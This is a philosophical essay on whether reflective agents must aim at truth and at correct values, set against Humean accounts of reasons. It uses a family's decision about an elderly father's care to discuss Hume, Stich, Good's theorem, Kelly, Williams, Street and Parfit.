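Davis argues that conflicts like this are common. His friends tell him he would understand the world better if he learned some econometrics, but he has a strong desire not to spend his summers that way. They could help his capacity to know only by interfering with his capacity to do what he wants. Davis proposes that they should do whatever best fits the rest of his beliefs and desires. This usually favours leaving people alone, even when they have chosen badly, because people build further plans and attachments around their choices. Someone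 who takes up a career that doesn't suit him may train for it, move house for it and come to care about it, so that stopping him would frustrate much of what he wants.

Ana's father has lived in his house for years, and his wish to stay is closely connected to his garden and his routines, so Davis's proposal gives it considerable weight. But if he also wants above all not to be a burden to his children, or is frightened at night, his wish to stay may fit badly with his other desires.

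Davis also makes the stronger claim that we are always required not to interfere but only sometimes required to help. Anyone can avoid interfering by doing nothing, whereas a person who tried to help everyone who needed it would have no time for anything else. If he is right, Ana may not move her father against his will, even if he is certain to fall. But Davis accepts that a patient could be right to take the drug that gives her a false belief, and so to interfere with her own knowledge in order to save it. If an agent's relation to other people is like her relation to her later self, it is hard to see why interfering with other people could never be right.

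According to Lindeman, Bukoski doubts that what Smith's theory requires of us is much like morality. Smith first called these requirements moral because they strikingly resemble the moral requirements we already accept. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* he says instead that moral reasons are the ones that apply to people regardless of what they want. This avoids relying on a resemblance, but it has the odd result that Ana's reason not to deceive herself about her father would be a moral reason even if nobody else could suffer from her mistake.

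In the same paper, Smith agrees that his argument leaves the content and weight of these reasons very vague, a worry he associates with Bukoski. He suggests that people could settle the details by agreeing on social rules, or that philosophers could work some of them out by imagining a world in which everyone is ideal and comparing it with ours. He expects that we would need some rules in any case. If the rest of his argument works, Ana's father's wish to stay counts for something, even if neither of his children cares about it. But the argument does not yet give Ana a correct answer about how much it should count against his safety.

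## Truth as a means to other ends

Smith's ideal agent wants to protect her knowledge for its own sake. A Humean doesn't have to attribute this desire to ordinary people to explain why they try to get the facts right. Ana's brother checks what the house is worth because he wants a good price, and if he wanted something else, he would check something else. If every case is like this, a reflective agent can do without a standing aim of getting the facts right, as long as it has some ends and enough sense to see that mistakes get in the way of them.

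### Hume on curiosity

In *Of curiosity, or the love of truth*, the last section of Book 2 of the *Treatise*, Hume agrees that people enjoy discovering truths but denies that they value a truth "merely" as truth. When we use compasses to check that two bodies are equal, we are usually as sure of the result as we would be of a mathematical proof, but only the proof gives us much pleasure. Adding up figures also gives us truth and certainty, but it is tedious. Hume concludes that we mainly enjoy the mental effort. We like following a mathematician's demonstration, but we would get little pleasure from someone who just told us the results, however much we trusted him.

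Besides requiring effort, the truth must seem important. Few mathematicians spend their time on the endless problems they could invent about conic sections. The need for importance puzzled Hume, because some scholars ruin their health and neglect their fortunes in search of truths they think useful to the world, yet show no concern for the world. His solution is that the importance of a truth only has to hold their attention. He compares them to a rich man who loves hunting partridges but does not enjoy shooting crows. The man doesn't need the food, but he cannot take the hunt seriously unless the birds are fit to eat.

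Hume then adds that people who pursue something for the pleasure of the pursuit "acquire a concern for the end itself". A hunter is upset when he misses, and a philosopher is upset to find an error in his reasoning, even if neither would care much about the prize on another day. So Hume allows that people can care about truth for its own sake, but this concern grows out of an activity they happen to enjoy, and someone with no taste for the activity might never acquire it. His account fits the claim that some people value truth for its own sake, but makes it look unlikely that all reflective agents do.

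Hume gives a separate explanation of why people want to know their neighbours' business, which they learn from gossip without effort. He thinks that doubt is uncomfortable because it keeps the mind moving from one idea to another, and that belief brings relief by fixing the mind on one of them. A stranger in a town may care nothing about its inhabitants at first, but after living there a while he becomes as curious as everyone else. But this explanation accounts for a wish to be certain better than a wish to be right. If Ana lies awake wondering whether her father has locked his door, a false belief that he has would let her sleep just as well as a true one. Still, she will try to find out whether he has, because she cannot end her doubt with an answer she thinks is false.

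### Stich's genie

Suppose a genie offers to change how you form beliefs so that you end up with more true ones and fewer false ones. In *The Fragmentation of Reason*, Stich (1991) claims that most people would not find this offer especially tempting once they saw clearly what truth is.

1. A belief is a state of the brain. We ordinarily match each such state to a possible state of affairs, and the belief is true if that state of affairs obtains.
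2. We could match beliefs to states of affairs in many other ways. We take the belief that Thales drank water to be about H2O. On another scheme it would be about H2O or XYZ, where XYZ is some other substance. Call a belief that comes out right on another scheme TRUE*.
3. We use our scheme instead of another largely because of historical accident.
4. When people realize this, most will see nothing desirable in itself about having true beliefs.
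5. Some kind of TRUE* belief would also serve our other ends better than true belief does, so truth is not the best means to those ends either.

The fourth step is doubtful. It is an accident that this particular man is Ana's father, and noticing this doesn't make her care about him any less. She also doesn't need to think about schemes for interpreting brain states. She wants to avoid believing that he has eaten when he hasn't, and she can want this without a theory of what makes her belief a belief about him.

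For the fifth step, Stich imagines Harry, who thinks his flight leaves at nine. It leaves at eight and crashes, so his mistake saves his life. We could define a property that belongs to Harry's false belief about the departure time and otherwise only to true beliefs. Harry would be better off with beliefs that had this property. Loewer (1993), in *The Value of Truth*, replies that this confuses how good a bet is with how it turns out. A bet that pays $1,000 unless someone draws an ace is better than one that pays $1,000 only if someone draws an ace, even if the next card is an ace. Likewise, knowing when the plane leaves was a good bet for Harry. To pick out the lucky false belief in advance, he would have had to know about the crash, and then he could have stayed at home.

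Loewer's reply shows that Stich's example does not take away truth's instrumental value. The reply does not show that truth is valuable for its own sake, but a Humean does not need truth to be.

### Papineau on wanting the truth

In *Normativity and Judgement* (1999), a symposium with Julia Tanney, David Papineau argues that there is "nothing constitutively normative about the end of truth". He compares truth in a belief to speed in a car. People who want a fast car ought to tune the engine, and people who want true beliefs ought to use reliable methods of forming them. In either case, the "ought" depends on someone wanting the thing or on some moral reason to value it. For example, it matters morally that people have true beliefs about the dangers of smoking.

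Papineau imagines an elderly man who avoids any evidence about how likely he is to develop cancer, because knowing would upset him. Many philosophers would say the man has some reason to seek the truth, even if his peace of mind outweighs it. Papineau thinks he need not have any. The man would have a reason if the truth could help him act, because true beliefs help people get what they want. But if he can do nothing about the cancer, his belief about it is unlikely to affect what he does. Papineau also doubts that every error matters morally. He asks whether it matters if musicologists are wrong about who played drums on Elvis's first session at Sun.

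The man arranges to have no evidence, so he is not believing against it. Papineau doubts that people can simply refuse to fit their beliefs to evidence they already have. So the man may still aim at the truth whenever he forms a belief, but he need not want to form one.

Papineau's position depends on being able to explain truth without mentioning norms. Some philosophers think a belief's content depends partly on how people ought to reason, and they would say the elderly man violates a norm of judgment regardless of what he wants. Papineau asks where such a norm would come from and why it should motivate anyone. Like Côté-Bouchard, he doesn't think it could come from the biological function of belief. His knuckles arguably evolved for hitting people, but that doesn't oblige him to hit anyone.

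Papineau's account of where the "ought" comes from faces a difficulty. John Broome convinced him that "you ought to tune your car" does not follow from the facts that you want speed and that tuning is necessary for it. Only the conditional claim holds, that you ought to tune it if you want speed, and Papineau agrees that this conditional "ought" still needs explaining. He says, fairly, that everyone faces this problem, not only people who share his view of belief. But until it is solved, a Humean who explains reasons for belief by their usefulness has not explained them in terms free of any "ought".

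### Kornblith on having any ends at all

W. V. Quine described the part of epistemology about how people should reason as "the technology of truth-seeking". McGrath reports in *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity* that Hilary Kornblith found this description unsatisfying because it doesn't explain why anyone should want the technology. One could equally well describe a technology for seeking falsehoods. In 1993 Kornblith proposed an answer that doesn't require anyone to care about truth.

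1. Everyone has desires and uses beliefs to weigh the costs and benefits of ways of satisfying them.
2. People do this better if the beliefs they use are true.
3. So everyone has a reason to want true beliefs, whatever else they want.
4. So everyone has a reason to want faculties that tend to produce true beliefs.

This lets the Humean say that everyone has a reason to care about truth without saying that everyone shares a final desire. Ana and her brother want different things for their father, but both would do badly if they misremembered conversations or couldn't follow a contract. Kornblith can also explain why people who care only about their own projects should want reliable faculties in general. They rarely know in advance which facts they will need, and a belief that seems useless may affect another that guides a decision.

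McGrath accepts that Kornblith has found a reason, but doubts that it is stronger than every competing one. Faculties that gave someone true beliefs about oncoming cars and toasters but flattering false ones about his popularity might serve him better than faculties that gave him the truth about everything. Kornblith had assumed, in reply to Stich, that faculties suited to ends other than truth would produce mostly false beliefs, but these selective faculties wouldn't. McGrath says that whether people can be selective in this way is an empirical question. Ana's plan of phoning only the cousin who says her father is fine suggests that they can, to some extent, although the habit might spoil her judgment about things that matter more to her.

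### What an answer is worth

Decision theorists can calculate how much a true answer is worth to someone. Suppose a doctor offers Ana's father a new drug, and her father asks her to decide whether he should take it. The drug works with probability 0.6. If we score each result by how good or bad it would be, success scores +10 and failure, with its side effects, scores −10.

| | Drug works (0.6) | Drug fails (0.4) |
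|---|---|---|
| Take it | +10 | −10 |
| Refuse it | 0 | 0 |

If Ana has to choose now, taking the drug has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2. Refusing it has a value of 0, so she should take it. Suppose she could first find out for certain whether it would work. She would take it if it would and refuse it if it wouldn't, so her expected value before finding out is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The information is therefore worth 6 − 2 = 4, and she should accept up to that much expense, effort or delay to get it.

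An imperfect test is worth less. Suppose a test gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the drug would work. If Ana accepts the drug only after a positive result, her expected value is 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4, so the test is worth 2. A test that is right 60 per cent of the time is worth nothing, because even after a negative result, accepting the drug would be no worse than refusing it.

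Perfect information can be worthless too. If a drug that fails does no harm, the −10 in the table becomes 0, and accepting now has an expected value of 6. Finding out first would also give Ana 6, because she might as well accept either way. The answer would still be a truth about her father's health, but it would no longer affect her choice. Ana may still be curious. The Humean will count that as one more thing she wants and won't expect everyone to share it.

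### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good published a general version of this result in 1967. He proved that making a free observation before a decision never lowers expected utility, and raises it if there is some chance that the observation will change which option is best. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) finds a forerunner of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, and Frank Ramsey had also anticipated it in an unpublished note.

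The proof compares two ways of using an observation with possible results e. In symbols, where EU(act | e) is the expected utility of an act given result e:

Σ P(e) × max EU(act | e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × EU(act | e)

On the left side, the agent waits for the result and then picks the best act given that result. On the right side, she picks one act now and sticks to it whatever the result. She can't do worse by waiting, because after any result she could still pick the act she would have chosen now. In the original drug case, the left side is 6 and the right side is 2.

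The theorem needs several assumptions.

1. The observation costs nothing, and "cost" includes distress and wasted time.
2. Making it does not affect the events on which the success of her options depends, and the same options remain open afterwards.
3. She revises her beliefs by conditionalization. That is, on learning exactly E, she gives any hypothesis the probability she previously gave it on the supposition that E.
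4. She chooses whatever has the highest expected utility, both before and after the observation.

*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the conclusion "clearly false" when it is stated without such assumptions. Suppose a sugar pill would relieve the father's headaches only if he believed it was a real drug. If he found out what was in it, it would stop working, so the second assumption fails. Papineau's elderly man is a counterexample to the first, because hearing news about his chances would make him miserable even if it came free of charge.

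Loewer uses the same mathematics against Stich. He shows that an accurate experiment is typically worth more than an inaccurate one to someone making a decision, and then compares a person who forms a true belief about the result with one who forms the opposite belief. In the drug case, suppose the test is perfect but Ana always misreads it. She will refuse the drug when it would work and accept it when it would fail, which gives her 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−10) = −4, much worse than not testing. Loewer has to suppose that she chooses her way of forming beliefs in advance and then forgets that she did, because nobody could keep trusting a belief she knew she had reversed.

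This is a better case for truth as a means than a general remark that knowledge is useful, because the Humean can use it to work out how much a truth is worth, and to whom. But it supports seeking only those truths that bear on a choice. If Ana's brother will sell the house whether or not their father is lonely, a free and perfect report on their father's loneliness is worth nothing to him. Good's theorem allows him to read the report but gives him no reason to. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, treats the epistemic value of gathering evidence separately from its pragmatic value.

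### Kelly's objection

Thomas Kelly objected in 2003 that evidence gives people reasons whether or not the truth is any use to them. *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), a course handout, lists some of his examples. Kelly has no interest in whether Bertrand Russell was right-handed or whether the American politician Hubert Humphrey was an only child, and he wants not to know how a certain film ends.

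1. If epistemic instrumentalism is true, evidence gives a person a reason to believe something only if having a true belief about it would serve one of her ends.
2. On some topics the truth serves none of her ends, and on others she would rather not know it.
3. Evidence on those topics gives her a reason for belief all the same.
4. So epistemic instrumentalism is false.

Ordinary talk gives the third step a good deal of support. If someone who has seen the film blurts out that the hero dies, Kelly may be annoyed, but he can hardly deny that he now has a reason to think so. It sounds paradoxical to say that you have overwhelming evidence for something but no reason to think it is true. People also offer you evidence without first asking what you want.

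Côté-Bouchard used similar examples to show that people can lack the aim of truth. Kelly argues that they still have their reasons for belief without it. This makes his objection awkward for defenders of the standing aim. If every reflective agent actually pursued the truth about everything, the instrumentalist could say that the truth about Humphrey serves that pursuit, and the second step of Kelly's argument would be false. A defender who relies on his objection should therefore treat the standing aim as normative, or limit it to questions that people are trying to answer.

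Kelly's earlier paper, *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes* (2002), also raises a problem for the teleological sense. It distinguishes the rationality of a belief from the rationality of doing something to acquire it. An athlete might perform better if she believed she would win, so it might make sense for her to try to acquire that belief, but the belief would still be irrational if the evidence was against it. Kelly also describes someone who believes exactly what her evidence supports at every moment, but who chooses what to investigate by how pleasant it would be to change her mind. She looks further only into questions on which the evidence is unwelcome. Over time her beliefs become more comfortable, though her evidence supports each of them. So a person can follow her evidence perfectly without having the truth as her overall goal.

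### Chances and policies

One instrumentalist reply is that any truth might be useful. Willoughby (2023), in *Against Universal Epistemic Instrumentalism*, discusses Max, who hopes to avoid learning how a television series ends when a colleague tells him which character died. Schroeder has argued that even a slight chance of promoting some end gives a person a reason. On this view, Max has a reason to believe his colleague because he might need the answer for a radio competition or to impress someone he likes that evening.

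Willoughby objects that if some chance of a good outcome is enough to give Max a reason to follow the evidence, such reasons are everywhere. There is also some chance that ignoring the evidence will turn out well for him, but nobody thinks this gives him a noticeable reason to ignore it. Schroeder therefore has to explain why people recognize the reason to follow the evidence but overlook the reason to ignore it. Schroeder answers, roughly, that some reasons belong to the task of believing itself and so carry special weight. Willoughby replies that such reasons would answer Kelly without any appeal to the radio competition. He also doubts that the chance is always there. We can imagine that Max cares only about getting through the day and watching his programme, and that a god has guaranteed that nothing he believes will affect either.

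A better reply appeals to standing policies. Adam Leite argued in 2007 that people serve their goals overall by accepting norms that favour believing on good evidence, even when a particular belief does them no good. This is partly right, since someone who often ignored evidence about trivial things might find it hard to stop when the stakes were high. But Willoughby raises a dilemma that critics have used against rule consequentialism, the view that right actions are those that follow the most beneficial rules. If following the policy in Max's case serves his ends, he already had an ordinary instrumental reason and didn't need the policy. If it doesn't, the reason to follow it there isn't instrumental.

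A defender of policies might accept that the reason comes from the policy but say that it still counts for something in every case. McGrath grants that this can happen with seatbelts. He has a good reason to wear one whenever he is in a moving car, and this gives him some reason to wear one even when he is only moving the car from his driveway to the street, though mild discomfort could outweigh it. But if he thinks his cat is outside and then sees it asleep on the bookshelf, he has a very strong reason to change his mind. If that reason came from a policy of following evidence, it should be as weak as his reason to wear the seatbelt in the driveway.

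The benefits of being someone who follows evidence would also be an odd sort of reason for giving up a belief. If asked why he no longer thinks that the cat is outside, McGrath would mention the cat, not those benefits. I think this is the more damaging of his two points, since a clever theory of policies might answer the other by making the reasons that policies provide stronger.

### Ends that a community shares

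Michelle Dyke bases reasons for belief on the aims of groups instead of individuals. On her view, a person can have a reason to follow the evidence because she belongs to a community that aims at the truth, even if she has no use for the truth herself. Dyke can therefore agree with Kelly that Max has a reason to believe his colleague. She can also explain why epistemic reasons feel different from practical ones when a false belief would suit someone better, by tying epistemic reasons to the community's aims and practical reasons to the person's own.

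It is hard to say why the community's aim gives Max a reason. If it does so only when he shares the aim, Kelly's cases still apply to any member who doesn't share it. If it does so whatever he wants, his reasons no longer depend on his own ends, and a Humean who accepts this has given up the main attraction of the view. Reasons might also vary strangely between communities. If the members of a sect aimed at unanimity instead of truth, they would seem to have reasons to ignore evidence, at least if they belonged to no other group.

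In a related proposal, Stephen Grimm holds that we assess a person's beliefs by how well they serve everyone's practical goals. Ana may not care whether a street in another town is one-way, but somebody might ask her. According to the handout on Kelly, Grimm relies on the principle that people must preserve whatever could be useful to others. The handout objects that this principle would forbid anyone to crumple a piece of paper, since somebody might need a smooth one.

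### Denying the intuition

Instrumentalists can also reject Kelly's third step. Brössel, Eder and Huber (2014), in *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality*, hold that evidence gives a person a reason to believe something relative to the goal of believing the truth about it. They compare this with buying a lottery ticket. If buying the ticket would maximize a person's expected gain, there is a financial reason to buy it, but she has an actual reason to buy it only if she has the goal of making money. Similarly, a man might have strong evidence that his wife is unfaithful but no actual reason to believe it, because thinking her faithful best serves his goals.

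They explain why Kelly's remark about overwhelming evidence sounds paradoxical by saying that truth is the default goal. When people discuss what to believe, they assume that everyone involved wants the truth unless something suggests otherwise. This explanation is plausible, but it still implies that the husband has no actual reason to believe what all his evidence supports. Many people will find that as hard to accept as the conclusion Kelly was attacking.

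Willoughby (2022), in *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, tries to show that such cases are rare. He calls health an "embedded" goal because it helps with so many other things that people have reason to look after it even if they never think about it. Someone may want a career today and a long walk tomorrow, and health is useful for both. Following the evidence is useful in the same way, because it gives people accurate beliefs, keeps them in practice and makes others willing to trust them. Willoughby thinks this explains why reasons to follow the evidence are much more stable than a reason to go for a walk, but he does not claim that they hold in every possible case.

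Willoughby also thinks that Kelly's cases are less ordinary than they look. Max probably doesn't want to offend his colleague by refusing to believe him. Even if he doesn't mind that, he may want to avoid seeming strange, or he may want a promotion. Once we remove every such end, we are imagining someone very unlike ourselves, and Willoughby questions how far we should trust our judgments about such a person.

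This is a reasonable warning about far-fetched examples. But Max could satisfy most of these ends by pretending to believe his colleague. Willoughby answers that few people lie well enough to flout the evidence regularly without anyone noticing. That is true, but pretending during one conversation about a television series would take little skill. And even if pretending were impossible, Max's wish for a promotion seems to have nothing to do with why his colleague's testimony supports the belief that the character died. The drawback of Willoughby's view is that evidence sometimes gives no reason, and when it does, the reason is often one that people would not recognize as their own.

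### Bondy's intermediate view

Patrick Bondy separates two questions that instrumentalists usually answer together: what makes a belief epistemically rational, and why anyone should care whether it is. He agrees with Kelly that a belief can be epistemically rational without serving any end, but he agrees with the instrumentalists that this rationality gives people a genuine reason only when they have a reason to get to the truth about the matter.

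An independent argument supports Bondy's answer to the first question. To choose a means rationally, a person must rationally believe that it suits her end. If that belief were rational only because holding it was a good means to some end, she would need another rational belief that holding it was a good means, and so on without limit. Bondy can stop the regress by saying that evidence makes the first belief rational. His answer can also account for Papineau's example of a man who spends a month counting the blades of grass in his garden. The man's belief about the number is justified, and he even has knowledge, though the counting was a waste of time.

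Bondy has to accept that a person can believe irrationally and have no reason to do anything about it. If Max refuses to believe his colleague, we can call him irrational, but he may be entitled to ignore the criticism, much as Celadus might when someone told him that throwing sand was against the rules. Kelly would find this unacceptable. It is less of a problem for a Humean, who already thinks that standards can apply to people without giving them reasons, and it seems easier to accept than the view that Max's reason comes from a radio competition or a promotion.

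Suppose a neighbour tells Ana's brother that their father often cries in the evenings. This is evidence that the father is lonely, whether or not the brother wants to hear it, and on Bondy's view the brother would be irrational to dismiss it. Whether he has any reason to care about being irrational depends on whether he has a reason to want the truth about his father. A Humean will look for that reason among the brother's ends, and if the brother wants only to sell the house, he may have no such reason. Bondy's view allows the reason to come from elsewhere, such as what a son owes his father. We cannot decide whether it does by asking what is useful to the brother, because we judge what is useful to him by his ends, and the question is whether those ends leave something out.

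## Whether an agent can be mistaken about values

Ana's brother has the facts right and wants only to sell the house. If that aim leaves out something that matters, a realist will say he is mistaken about value, much as he would be mistaken about the house if he thought its leaking roof was sound. Humeans can't say quite that, but they can identify more ways for him to be wrong about what he has reason to do than their critics sometimes allow.

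### What Williams counts as a mistake

In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes the petrol in front of him for gin. Williams thinks it more natural to say that the man only believes he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, even though his wish for gin would explain his doing so. He would be acting rationally relative to his false belief, but a desire gives someone no reason if it rests on a false belief, or if he is wrong about what would satisfy it.

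Williams has a broad view of deliberation. He starts from everything that motivates a person, including loyalties, projects and patterns of emotional reaction as well as desires, and none of it has to be selfish. In later work he held that someone has a reason to do something only if a "sound deliberative route" leads to it from these motives. Besides finding means to an end, a person might fit two ends together by pursuing one first, decide which of them matters more to her, or work out what would make for an entertaining evening, given that she wants one. Imagining an outcome can also change what she wants. Ana may like the idea of a care home by the sea for her father, but stop wanting it when she pictures him there in February.

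On this view the brother could be mistaken in several ways. He may have a false belief about means, if selling now would bring a tax bill that he could avoid by waiting. He may not know what he would want if he were better informed, because he has never seen his father on a bad evening or hasn't noticed how attached he still is to him. Or his attitudes may be inconsistent. If he expects his children to respect his wishes one day, he may find on reflection that he can't keep disregarding his father's wishes.

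Williams denies that reasons extend any further than this. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insist that he should join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no deliberation from his own motives would lead him to enlist. His family still think he has a reason to enlist. Williams calls this an external reason, and argues against such reasons roughly as follows.

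1. If something is a reason for Owen to enlist, he could enlist for that reason, so it must be able to motivate him.
2. It does not motivate him now. So he would have to acquire the motive by coming to believe that he has the reason.
3. He would have to reach this belief by deliberating correctly. It would not be enough for his family's rhetoric to carry him away.
4. Deliberation has to start from motives he already has. If it could lead from those to enlisting, he had an internal reason all along. If it could not, it has nowhere to start.
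5. So he has no external reason to enlist.

A realist will question the fourth step. Perhaps Owen could come to see value in something without deriving it from what he already wants, which is roughly how Kirwin thinks of deliberation. Williams says there are no fixed boundaries between rational thought and inspiration or conversion. If a conversion can count as sound deliberation, Owen might come to care about his father from almost any starting point. Williams accepts this vagueness. He thinks anyone who calls Owen irrational has to explain what makes him irrational, and that without some basis in Owen's own motives the charge is bluff, though we can still call a person selfish or cruel.

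That seems fair about irrationality, but the value claim requires only that people can be wrong, which they can be without reasoning badly. Someone fooled by an excellent forgery is rational but mistaken about the facts. Ana's brother might similarly be missing something about value that he couldn't discover by reasoning from his present motives. Williams can reply that we can understand why Ana argues with him without supposing this. When we tell a man who claims not to care about his health that he has a reason to take his medicine, we may be assuming that at some level he wants to be well. Ana probably assumes something similar about her brother.

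### Caligula

To test whether Humeans overlook some mistakes about value, philosophers imagine agents who have made none of the mistakes Humeans recognize. Allan Gibbard's example is an ideally coherent Caligula, who knows all the relevant facts, has perfectly consistent attitudes, and values torturing people for fun above everything else.

Sharon Street calls her view Humean constructivism. Constructivists hold that facts about reasons depend on people's attitudes. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, quotes Street's definition, on which something is a reason for a person if the judgment that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgments about reasons. Caligula judges that torture would amuse him and that this is a reason to go ahead. His judgment withstands such scrutiny because nothing else he accepts counts against it.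 As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* explains, Street accepts that he might have no reason not to torture people. Some philosophers regard this as a serious problem for her view.

Street tries to make the result easier to accept. She points out that the conditions for ideal coherence are very strict and actual human beings are unlikely to meet them. Any real tyrant probably has some attitude that counts against what he does. She also thinks that if we imagined the coherent Caligula in full and vivid detail, he would seem so unlike us that the verdict would be less shocking. On her view, his victims and everyone who cares about them still have excellent reasons of their own to stop him.

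These points reduce the practical importance of the case, but they don't answer the realist, who thinks that Caligula is getting something wrong even if people like him are rare. Barros (2019), in *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, accepts the relativism and tries to explain why we still disagree with Caligula instead of merely differing from him. He recommends a theory of language on which the same claim can be true when one person makes it and false when another does. We and Caligula can then contradict each other about whether he should stop and both be right, which is not what most people mean when they call him mistaken.

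Kantian constructivists deny that a coherent Caligula is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) sets out Korsgaard's argument. When people choose their ends rationally, they treat their choice as what makes those ends valuable, so they must value the capacity for rational choice. This capacity is the same in everyone, so they must value it in other people too, and a Mafioso who doesn't is incoherent. If Korsgaard is right, Humeans can say by their own test that Caligula is mistaken. But he might value his own power to choose and care nothing for anyone else's, and it is hard to see how that would be contradictory. Smith had similar trouble extending his argument from an agent's later self to strangers.

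Street also argues that realists should expect their own values to be wrong. If the truth about value is independent of everyone's attitudes, then many coherent sets of values are possible and most of them are wrong. Our own set would be like a lottery ticket, and we should expect it to lose, leaving us as hopeless at recognizing value as the realist thinks Caligula is. A realist can reply that lottery tickets have equal chances because of how lotteries work, and that nobody has shown that kindness and torture for fun are equally likely to be worth valuing. This is a good answer to the argument about odds, but it relies on the values we already have, and Caligula could rely on his in the same way.

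### Pain on future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will come on a Tuesday. He would choose an agonizing operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He knows that when Tuesday comes he will mind the pain as much as anyone would, and that Tuesday is only a name in a calendar. Parfit concluded, "Preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational."

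Some Humeans could agree with Parfit about this man. Chappell (2021) notes in *Parfit's Ethics* that someone who bases reasons on desires might still require desires to fit together and avoid arbitrary distinctions. The man could meet this requirement, however, by becoming indifferent to agony on every day. That would make him more consistent but, in Chappell's view, take him further from the truth.

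Street has defended the man, and *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to her, describes two ways she fills in the story. In the first, his preferences change at midnight. On Tuesday he tries to undo the plans he made on Monday, almost as if a different person took over his body once a week. In the second, he stays indifferent throughout Tuesday. Street calls this version Indy and imagines that he regards his pain with the detachment of a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. Indy doesn't seem obviously irrational.

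The reply objects that Indy's case doesn't test the original idea. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday. So his pain feels different to him on Tuesdays, and he may simply prefer to have pain when it won't make him suffer. A proper test needs someone whose pain feels the same every day and who discounts it only because he thinks of the day as a Tuesday. This person could face a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday, when he will wrongly believe it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

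Street could accept that the man would choose Tuesday and deny that he is mistaken, but that denial is much harder to believe than her claim about Indy. Parfit generalized the point in what Chappell calls the Agony Argument. He argued that everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony, whatever they care about now, and that theories that base reasons on present desires seem unable to explain this. David Sobel answered in 2011 that someone who will later have a reason to get something may already have a reason to help bring it about. On this view, the man has a reason today to choose Wednesday because he will want the pain to stop when Tuesday comes.

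Chappell replies that this gives authority to desires the man doesn't yet have, which conflicts with Williams's starting point. It would also give a future desire to be in agony the same standing as a future desire to avoid it. The first objection matters only to Humeans who follow Williams closely, but the second matters to all Humeans because it concerns what people have reason to want. But agony is an unusually easy case for the realist, since the man will hate it when it comes. Ana could be sure that agony is bad and still wonder whether there is a correct weight to give her father's wish to stay.

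### A pill for facts and a pill for values

Suppose Ana's brother could take a pill that corrected all his factual beliefs. For the reasons Kornblith gave, he would usually have good reason to take it, whatever his ends were, because it would not change those ends.

Suppose there are truths about value, and a second pill would replace his final ends with the correct ones. When he decides whether to take it, he has to judge it by his current ends. Suppose selling the house scores +10 by those ends and letting his father stay scores −5. If the pill would make him let his father stay, taking it leads to an outcome 15 points worse than selling. That outcome might be wonderful by the standards he would have afterwards, but he doesn't have those standards when he decides.

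The difference between the pills is quite general. Let U measure how well an act serves his present ends, and V how well it serves the correct ones. If his beliefs and options stay the same, then

U(the act that V ranks highest) ≤ U(the act that U ranks highest)

because nothing can score higher on U than whatever U ranks highest. The two sides are equal only when an act that is best by the correct ends is also among the best by his own. Better information leaves U in charge of his choices, whereas the second pill hands them over to V.

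He might still take the second pill if Ana offered him enough money, or if people would trust him more afterwards. He would also have a reason to take it if one of his present ends was to value what is really worth valuing. But that end is the very aim the value claim says he has, so we can't assume he has it. Almost any end gives a person some use for true beliefs about the facts, which supports the fact claim, but there is no similar argument for the value claim.

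A realist will say that the brother shouldn't judge his present ends by those same ends. If they are wrong, he may have a reason to take the pill that he cannot appreciate. Some realists might still hesitate to recommend it, because it would change his ends without helping him understand why they were mistaken. Schafer, for one, would want him to understand why his father's wishes matter, and the pill alone wouldn't give him that understanding.

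If Ana expected the pill to correct how much weight she gives her father's wish to stay, she might take it gladly. She might be much less willing if she expected to learn from it that strangers matter so much more than her father that she should stop visiting him. A Humean will say her reluctance shows that she cares about her father and not about value as such. But she may be reluctant only because she doubts that the pill's values are correct, as most of us would.

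### Being unsure of one's own values

Humeans can say that Ana has something close to an aim at true values, because she can be uncertain about what she cares about. She may not know whether she would care more about her father's safety or about his staying at home if she were well informed and had pictured both outcomes clearly. This gives her a reason to find out before she decides, perhaps by arranging a fortnight's trial at the care home, talking to families who have made each choice, or noticing what upsets her when she imagines the house empty. The usual argument for gathering information applies to learning about her own ends too.

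This explains much of what people do when they ask what really matters. It explains why Ana can be humble about her present opinions, listen to someone who disagrees with her, and later admit that she was wrong. It also gives her a reason to keep her options open, since she might otherwise rule out something she later learns she cared about most. Humeans can therefore reject the charge that, on their view, people can be mistaken only about how to achieve their ends.

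There may be no fact about what she would want if she were informed. If Williams is right that deliberation has no fixed boundaries, she might reason soundly to different conclusions depending on how she imagines her father's future. She also has to compare how much is at stake under each hypothesis about her ends, and may have no common scale for doing so.

The substitute is also only partial because it concerns Ana herself. What she would want on reflection depends on what she is like, so someone else asking the same question about themselves might correctly reach the opposite answer. A Caligula who was uncertain about his values and investigated them carefully enough would learn that he did want to torture people. And if Ana's brother has no doubts about what he wants, he has no uncertainty to give him a reason to investigate, though he might be wrong to be so sure.

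### Whether knowing what matters would settle what to do

A third pill could give the brother knowledge of the truth about value, including how much his father's wishes ought to count, without directly changing his ends. J. L. Mackie thought that if there were objective values, anyone acquainted with them would pursue them, and this was one reason he found them too strange to believe in. Parfit disagreed. As Chappell explains, he held that a person can know a truth about what he has reason to do and not be moved by it, though he would then be irrational. On Parfit's view, the pill might not change the brother's plans.

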